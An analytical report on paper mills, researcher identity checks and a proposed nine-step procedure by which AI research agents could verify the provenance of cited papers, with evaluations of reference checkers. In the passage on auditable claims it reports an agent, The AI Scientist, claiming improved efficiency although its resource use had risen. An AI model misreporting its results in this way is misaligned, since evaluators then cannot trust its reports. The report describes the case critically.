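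The framework asks publishers to match identity checks to the risk. Guest editors, for instance, can approve many papers, so they need closer checks than co-authors do. Researchers could prove their identity with, for example, an institutional login, a confirmed institutional email address, validated items on an ORCID profile, a passport service or a video call. STM presented the draft for consultation in *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing*. Its coordinator, Richard Northover, stresses in *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (a slide summary with the same title as the 2024 report) that publishers decide for themselves whether to adopt any of it.

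In April 2026, Tim Lloyd wrote in *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* that "relatively little has changed to date" and that most editorial systems still accept a personal email address as proof of identity. He partly blames publishers' dependence on a few large software providers, which are slow to change their systems.

Lloyd, who belongs to STM's working group and runs a company that sells identity services, argues that even small extra costs could make mills unprofitable. That seems plausible for fake reviewers, whom mills need in bulk and can now create for free. It is less convincing for authorship, because five author places sell for about $3,000 at the median advertised prices, and a $20 check on each author would cost the mill only $100.

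ORCID relies on "trust markers", items on a researcher's profile that a member organisation has validated, such as a job confirmed by a university or a grant confirmed by a funder. ORCID shows each item's source, so readers can distinguish trust markers from information researchers entered themselves (ORCID, 2022). The medical data repository PhysioNet says in *Trust Markers with ORCID* (2022) that it already looks for them when deciding who may use sensitive datasets. Shillum, Petro and Demeranville of ORCID argue in *How PIDs Demonstrate Identity* that building up such records protects research integrity better than a one-off identity check.

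Universities have been slow to add these markers. Across 9,720 institutions, SCImago Labs found that affiliations added by the institution itself account for just under 1% of the ORCID records it could link to its data. If 1% of honest researchers had such a marker and no invented ones did, its absence would lower the odds that a researcher is real by only 1%. The Scholarly Kitchen suggests that missing "honest" signals can help expose problem papers, but this works only for signals that most honest papers have. ORCID's *Collaborative Insights* (2026) describes a recommended practice for trust markers from the standards body NISO as still "emerging".

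Publishers have added more markers than anyone else, according to ORCID, but a publisher's marker shows only that a work exists. A mill paper in a participating journal can get its buyer the same marker as an honest paper. Markers for works in repositories are weaker evidence still. DataCite's *Why don't my works have a trust marker in ORCID* explains that a work gets a green check mark if DataCite adds it automatically, but not if the researcher adds it by hand. The automatic process uses the ORCID iD in the DOI record, and Baglioni, Manghi and colleagues (2021) found in *We Can Make a Better Use of ORCID* that Zenodo and Figshare let uploaders enter any iD.

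These errors were rare, and most were probably accidental. Baglioni and colleagues estimated that 0.3% of the ORCID iDs in publication records did not exist, and that 0.5% of profiles with at least one work had been wrongly attached to someone else's work. They describe both figures as lower bounds, and they could not count fake profiles.

### Real academics with fake papers

The most serious objection to identity checks is that a paper mill's customers are usually real people. A doctor who buys a paper to get promoted needs it to appear under their own name, so the ORCID profile, hospital email and staff page are all genuine even though the science is false.

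Reporters at the Estonian science news site Novaator secured authorship of a finished paper in 20 days, with a few WhatsApp messages and $800, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). Such sales rarely show up in retraction notices. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science and found that less than 2% cited misconduct over authorship. He points out that publishers can document only what they can prove, and the sales happen in private conversations. In STM's survey, the second most common pattern was dishonest people using their own email addresses.

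Authors who would pass an identity check can fill entire topics with suspect papers. Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world’s scientific literature* reports that the cancer researcher Steven Zielske went through some 150 papers on cancer and the gene SNHG1, nearly all from Chinese hospitals, and concluded that a majority looked fake. He relied on scientific errors in the papers, some of which listed genetic sequences that were "just gibberish" or matched a different gene. Confirming the authors' jobs would not have helped him. His conclusion was one reader's judgment, not a formal count.

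Identity checks would still make some fraud harder. Authors could not easily review their own papers under another name, and STM's publishers rated fake reviewers among the most common and serious problems. Reliable identifiers such as ORCID iDs also help publishers notice that a new author has earlier retractions, which they otherwise struggle to do, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *How Identifiers Can Help Publishers Do a Better Job* (2024). Hylke Koers of STM accepts that no framework can end all fraud but expects this one to make misconduct easier to trace, as The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) reports. Easier tracing would deter people only if their employers acted on the misconduct it revealed.

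Records of activity are better suited to this problem, but a real doctor can easily fake some of them. A dishonest doctor can apply for ethics approval and register a trial as easily as an honest colleague, then never recruit a patient. Spence's argument requires a record to be harder for the dishonest doctor to produce, and here there is almost no difference. There is one only when the record depends on doing the work, as a sequencing run does.

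Much of the molecular cancer research that paper mills favour leaves no such record. An experiment on purchased cells in a laboratory's own incubator may not need patient approval, trial registration or a shared instrument. The supplier's invoices and the laboratory's notebooks could show whether it happened, but outsiders rarely see either.

Several records are harder to fake than one only if separate institutions keep them. One hospital may run its doctors' email accounts, write the staff directory and appoint the ethics committee, so a corrupt official there might supply a false email address, directory entry and ethics approval. A forger would have to fake records from a national funder or an observatory abroad separately.

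### Person, activity and result

ORCID profiles, institutional email addresses and staff directories can show that a researcher exists and works at the institution listed in the paper, provided that someone other than the researcher confirmed the details. DOIs, server dates and index entries show that a document existed by a certain time and where it appeared.

Grants, ethics approvals and trial registrations mostly date from before a study begins, so they show that someone planned it and got money or permission for it. A facility log is evidence that an instrument ran, although the user may have labelled the samples falsely or reported different numbers in the paper.

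The raw data are the only direct evidence for a result, but the author controls them. They are much more convincing if the instrument stamped each file with a run number and time that match the facility's log, because a forger would then have to alter both the files and the log. Another researcher can also rerun the analysis on the files to see whether it produces the published numbers. Peer reviewers usually don't check the log or rerun the analysis, so their approval is only an opinion about the manuscript.

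## How a research agent could verify provenance

A research agent can look up many of these records while it works, often in free databases. The nine steps below put the lookups in a workable order. Researchers have built and tested tools for some of the steps, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

### The procedure

1. **Resolve the identifier.** The agent follows the paper's DOI and also searches for its title. It needs to do both because a wrong DOI may be a simple slip. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a study of AI-written bibliography entries across 931 papers, in which the DOI was the detail most often wrong. If a database fails to respond, the agent records "unresolved", not "does not exist".
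2. **Compare the details with the registry.** The agent gets the title, authors, journal and dates from Crossref or DataCite and compares them with the document. Initials, abbreviated journal names and a year's gap between preprint and publication are normal. A different author list needs an explanation, as does a registration date years after the printed one.
3. **Check for retractions and expressions of concern.** The agent looks up the DOI in the free Retraction Watch database and on the publisher's page. It attaches the result to every note it takes from the paper, so that the warning is still there when it writes the report.
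4. **Check the venue.** The agent confirms that the journal's title, ISSN and web address belong together, and that no index had dropped the journal before the paper appeared. This can expose invented and hijacked journals. A reputable journal is only weak evidence that the work took place.
5. **Look for a record held by an institution that gains nothing from the paper.** Depending on the study, this could be a trial registry's entry, a funder's list of grants or an observatory's log. The agent compares the investigators, dates and number of patients, since an author could cite someone else's registration. If such studies normally leave no outside record, the agent notes "not applicable" and does not count this against the paper.
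6. **Trace sources to their origin and count each origin once.** A trial, the university's press release and three news stories about it are one source. Several papers about the same patients are also one source. Shared trial numbers, datasets, images or reference lists can reveal a common origin.
7. **Check that the passage supports the claim.** The agent finds the relevant passage, saves it beside the claim, and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A page on the right topic is not enough. When Onweller and colleagues allowed agents more searches, over 92% of the cited pages were still relevant, even as the share of supported claims fell sharply.
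8. **Repeat the checks before writing the conclusion.** For each claim that the conclusion depends on, the agent returns to the original source instead of relying on its notes. Any source that arrived late goes through all the earlier steps, because Zhu and colleagues' agents were most easily misled by documents that appeared just before they wrote their reports.
9. **Report what it could not verify.** The agent might write that a trial has a valid DOI and no retraction notice, but that it found no registration.

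Ordinary software can do most of the first four steps for every source. The next three take longer, so the agent can reserve them for the papers that matter most to its conclusion.

An agent that stops after the first step can still be misled. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, taking all its references from a script rather than from memory. The script searches Semantic Scholar, considers up to 25 papers per query and keeps 8 to 15 references in total. This should prevent hallucinated references, but the script ranks papers by citation count, so a citation ring could push its own papers to the top.

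### How the evidence combines

Few of these checks are conclusive alone, so the agent has to combine them. It can express its confidence in a paper as odds and update them each time it finds a record:

new odds = old odds × (share of genuine papers with the record) / (share of fabricated papers with the record).

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 papers on clinical trials are genuine, so the odds that any one paper is genuine are 9 to 1. The agent finds a matching registration, dated before the trial began, for 60% of the genuine papers and 2% of the fabricated ones. Finding a registration multiplies the odds by 60/2, or 30, to 270 to 1. Finding none multiplies them by 40/98, or about 0.41, which lowers them only to about 3.7 to 1.

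| What the agent finds | Genuine papers | Fabricated papers | Odds that a paper is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing checked yet | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 to 1 |
| A matching registration | 5,400 | 20 | 270 to 1 |
| No registration | 3,600 | 980 | 3.7 to 1 |
| A registration and ethics approval | 4,860 | 15 | 324 to 1 |

A missing registration is therefore weak evidence of fabrication. An agent that rejected every paper without one would exclude 980 fabricated papers but also 3,600 genuine ones.

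The last row of the table shows why the agent can't just multiply the effects of several records. Suppose ethics approval is as informative as registration on its own, so the agent finds it for 60% of genuine papers and 2% of fabricated ones. Multiplying by 30 a second time would give odds of 8,100 to 1. But this assumes that a fabricated paper with a registration is no more likely than other fabricated papers to have ethics approval. In practice, a doctor who goes to the trouble of registering an imaginary trial would probably get approval for it too.

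If 15 of the 20 registered fabrications and 4,860 of the 5,400 registered genuine papers have approval, the odds that a registered paper with approval is genuine are 324 to 1. Approval multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and an agent that treated the records as independent would overstate the final odds by a factor of 25.

The result also depends on the starting odds. In a subject where half the papers are fabricated, finding the same registration would give odds of 30 to 1 that the paper is genuine, and finding none would make it more likely to be fabricated than genuine. To use this method, the agent would need measured percentages for each kind of record and study, and few exist. The odds also apply only to whether the work took place, not to whether its conclusion is correct.

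### What reference checkers achieve

Most existing tools check whether a reference exists and whether its details are right, as in the first two steps. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) released a checker and a test set of 6,475 real and 2,967 fake references. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real references and collected the other 467 from manuscripts and other scholarly sources. The checker first looks for a reference among those it has already verified, then searches the web, and finally tries scholarly sites such as Google Scholar. It classifies a reference as fake if it finds no matching work or if an important detail, such as an author, is wrong.

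In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) added a third verdict for unresolved cases. Their checker, CiteTracer, uses it when, for example, a reference gives an author as "Kate" instead of "Katherine" or includes a page number that no database lists. They tested CiteTracer on references in which they had changed one detail, and on 957 fakes from papers that two conferences had rejected.

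| Checker | References tested | Fakes caught | Genuine references called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | Collected from real sources | 444 of 467 (95%) | 149 of 2,889 (5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | Same as above | 366 of 467 (78%) | 1,379 of 2,889 (48%) |
| GPTZero | Same as above | 338 of 467 (72%) | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) |
| CiteTracer | Synthetic, read from PDFs | 1,130 of 1,132 (99.8%) | 69 of 1,015 (7%) |
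| CiteTracer | Synthetic, read from bibliography files | 1,154 of 1,156 (99.8%) | 34 of 1,023 (3%) |
| CiteTracer | Fakes from rejected papers | 929 of 957 (97%) | Not measured |

When fakes are rare, even a 5% false alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 0.4% of references on arXiv were hallucinated in August 2025. At that rate, 10,000 references would include about 40 hallucinated ones. CiteAudit's checker would catch about 38 of them and wrongly flag about 514 genuine references, so 93% of its flags would be false alarms. People would need to review the flags before anyone acted on them, as Li, Lin and Ma recommend for their own tool.

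Results on synthetic references are a poor guide to performance on real ones. In CiteAudit's synthetic test, GPT-5.2 labeled none of the 3,586 genuine references as fake, but in the other test it mislabeled nearly half of the genuine references. Shi and colleagues consider the two tests consistent, but they statistically compared only the share of fakes that GPTZero caught, which was 72% in both. GPTZero's false alarm rate was 17% in the synthetic test and 47% in the other.

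GPTZero's result is also hard to reconcile with its use at ICLR 2026, where it flagged only about 1.3% of references for manual checking. Its settings may have been different there, or the conference may have ignored minor errors. CiteTracer's results may also be flattering, because most of its real-world fakes came from papers that ICLR had already rejected for fabricated references, so the test left out any fakes that the conference had missed. CiteTracer accepted none of the 957 as real. It left 28 unresolved and called the rest fake.

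Invented papers are easier to detect than small errors in references to real papers. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi et al., 2026) tested a checker on 792 physics references. The checker classified 88.9% correctly, compared with 83.2% for the best general-purpose model with web search. Its F1 score, which falls when a tool misses cases or raises false alarms, was 98.3 out of 100 for invented papers but 81.7 for small errors such as a wrong year. A single language model wrote all the errors, and 85% of the original references led to arXiv, so the checker may do worse on more varied references.

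### Checking claims and retractions

*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a cited source supports the claim. If the full text is available, the tool selects the paragraphs closest to the claim, and a small model looks for sentences that support or contradict it. Only unclear cases go to a large model. The team tested the tool with 23 models on 6,350 false citations, 25 for each of 254 papers in different fields. A language model wrote the errors, and experts checked them.

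BibAgent scored between 80% and 100%, depending on the model. The same models scored 55% to 97% when they read the whole paper instead, which meant processing far more text. But the scoring was generous, because a tool passed if any one of three attempts gave the right verdict and explanation. A tool with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt would pass 87.5% of such tests. The test also contained no correct citations, so it doesn't show how often BibAgent would flag a correct one.

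When a paper is behind a paywall, BibAgent relies on what other papers attribute to it. It needs at least six freely available papers that cite the paywalled paper, and it gives more weight to highly cited papers and prestigious journals. On 3,810 of the simpler cases, this method scored 54% to 80%, while models that searched the web scored 2% to 36%. However, a paper mill could meet the minimum by publishing six papers that cite a seventh, so the agent would first have to check whether the citing papers shared an origin.

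In *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce the computation needed for such checks. They used a language model's judgments to train a smaller model that also examines the citation network. Their method outperformed earlier ones on three real-world datasets and used less computation.

The evidence on retraction checks is more informal. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tested AI search tools with a paper that its journal had retracted with little publicity in 2021. Ai2 Scholar QA had mentioned a famous retraction in his earlier test but summarised this paper without a warning. Undermind had not mentioned the famous retraction but did mention this one, apparently because its record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title.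 Two other tools, scite and Primo, had retraction warnings in their records but could leave them out of their answers.

Tay also gave chatbots a PDF with "RETRACTED" printed across its pages, and they summarised it without mentioning the retraction. He recommends that tools exclude retracted papers by default and use ordinary code to label any they do cite. Each test used only one paper and the tools have since changed, but his results show how a retraction warning in the index can be missing from the answer.

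Agents could also look up warnings about fabricated references if such warnings existed. The *Lancet* audit calls for research integrity databases to add a category for these references, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

### A proposal for auditable claims

The agent's notes from these checks help readers only if they can see which note belongs to which claim. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that agents keep a map linking each claim to its evidence. They describe an experiment in which an agent called The AI Scientist tried to reduce the computing resources needed to train a neural network. Accuracy rose, but so did resource use, and the agent still reported improved efficiency. Evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to find out what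 had happened.

In the proposed map, each source has an identifier, an excerpt and the time the agent retrieved it. Links lead from the sources through the agent's reasoning to its claims, and each supporting link has a strength between 0 and 1. Rasheed and colleagues suggest four measures of the result:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source.
- **Provenance soundness** measures whether the cited sources actually support the claims.
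- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent detects and reports.
- **Audit effort** is the work a reviewer needs to do to check the report, which should be far less than the work of producing it.

The proposal includes a worked illustration but no experiment. A report based on a fabricated trial could also score perfectly on coverage and soundness. The formal definition has four kinds of link, which show that one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. None would record that two sources came from the same study, so the map would need another kind to prevent double counting.

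### Objections

Checking records could shut out honest researchers who have few records to check. Independent scholars have no institutional email address, and a small hospital may have no grants or instrument logs that outsiders can see. The checking tools can add to this disadvantage. Khajavi and colleagues warn that their checker may work less well in fields where papers are poorly indexed. Li, Lin and colleagues say that BibAgent's false alarms may fall more heavily on some disciplines and on non-native authors, and that its weighting could favour prestigious journals.

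An agent can reduce the problem by comparing papers with others from the same region and field. Suppose it can find registrations for only 10% of genuine trials in a poorer region and, as before, 2% of fabricated ones. A missing registration would then lower the odds that a paper is genuine from 9 to 1 to about 8.3 to 1, rather than to the 3.7 to 1 calculated from the general figures. An agent that required odds of at least 5 to 1 would therefore accept an honest paper that it would have rejected using the general figures.

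Even with this adjustment, registered papers would have much higher odds. If the agent cited the papers with the highest odds first, researchers at rich institutions would get most of the attention. It would be fairer to use the odds only to decide which papers need a warning, then choose among the rest by their relevance and methods.

The checks also take time and money. CiteAudit's checker needs about 11 seconds for ten references, but people must then review its flags. Li, Lin and Ma warn that CiteTracer's searches of eight databases can exceed the databases' limits on automated requests, which leaves the tool with less evidence. An agent can save work by storing earlier results and limiting the slow checks to the most important papers. If a report cites 60 papers but its conclusion depends on only six, and a full check takes ten minutes per paper, fully checking only those six would take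 one hour instead of ten.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking claims during writing takes less work than reconstructing the evidence later. They expect automated checks of the map to take milliseconds per claim, but they have not measured the resources the whole system needs. Their estimate leaves out steps such as finding a trial's registration or obtaining a paywalled paper.

Forgers will adapt to any published procedure. If mills began to register imaginary trials, and the share of fabricated papers with a registration rose from 2% to 20%, finding a registration would multiply the odds that a paper is genuine by 3 instead of 30. Li, Lin and colleagues likewise expect some people to write misleading citations designed to get past BibAgent's thresholds. Keeping the procedure secret can help for a while, but it also prevents honest authors from challenging mistakes. Records that are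 hard to fake even when forgers know the agent checks them, such as a registry's server dates, offer better protection. The agent's developers would still need to update the percentages regularly and stop using records that no longer distinguish genuine papers from fakes.

Relying on records also gives power to the organisations that keep them. A registry could raise its fees, make mistakes or give in to a government that wants a critic's work removed. If agents used by millions of people relied on that registry, the damage would spread quickly. Douceur's proof suggests that a large system needs some authority to establish identity, but an agent can avoid depending on just one. It can accept records from several unrelated organisations, treat a missing record as "unverified" instead of "false", and list the records it used so that authors can object. But each additional organisation gives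 forgers another place to seek a false record.

### A test of the whole procedure

A fair test of the procedure would need papers known to be genuine or fabricated from evidence other than the records the agent checks. Auditors could confirm genuine papers by visiting laboratories and inspecting notebooks, samples and invoices. The fabricated papers could be ones whose authors confessed, or ones where investigators with access to the laboratory found that the work never took place. The two groups should match in field, region, year and type of journal. Researchers should also hide the retraction notices for half of the fabricated papers, because a newly published fabrication would not have a notice yet.

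They would put the papers in a private copy of a search index and give three versions of the same agent the same questions. One version would have no extra checks, another would use the instructions and second agent that Zhu and colleagues tested, and the third would follow the nine steps. All three should have the same budget, because extra searching alone might improve the results.

The test would measure two kinds of error:

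- **Fabricated papers accepted:** the share of fabricated papers that the agent uses as evidence without a warning.
- **Genuine papers rejected:** the share of genuine papers that the agent leaves out as untrustworthy or labels as suspect.

An agent could avoid both errors by marking every paper unresolved. The researchers should therefore report the results twice, counting unresolved papers first as accepted and then as rejected.

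They should also report both error rates for each combination of region and field, because an average can hide unfair treatment. Suppose 90% of genuine papers come from rich regions, and the agent rejects 2% of those but 20% of the genuine papers from poorer regions. The overall rejection rate for genuine papers would be only 3.8%.

This makes the test large. If the true rejection rate is about 5%, measuring it to within two percentage points takes about 456 genuine papers per group. Four regions and three fields make 12 groups, which would need almost 5,500 papers. A pilot accurate to within five points would need about 73 papers per group, or nearly 900 in total. Finding enough confirmed fabrications in every group might be harder, and some groups might have to rely on fakes made for the test and kept in the private index.

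The researchers should decide in advance what would count as success. They might require the version with the nine steps to accept fabricated papers at no more than half the rate of the better of the other two versions, while rejecting no more than 5% of genuine papers in any group. They could then repeat the test with one step removed at a time to find out which steps are worth keeping.

A final round should measure how well the procedure works when forgers know about it. A separate team would read the procedure and, on a budget similar to a paper mill's, create new fakes for the private index that are meant to pass the checks. If the agent accepted as many fakes as the version without the extra checks, the procedure would work only against forgers who had not read it.
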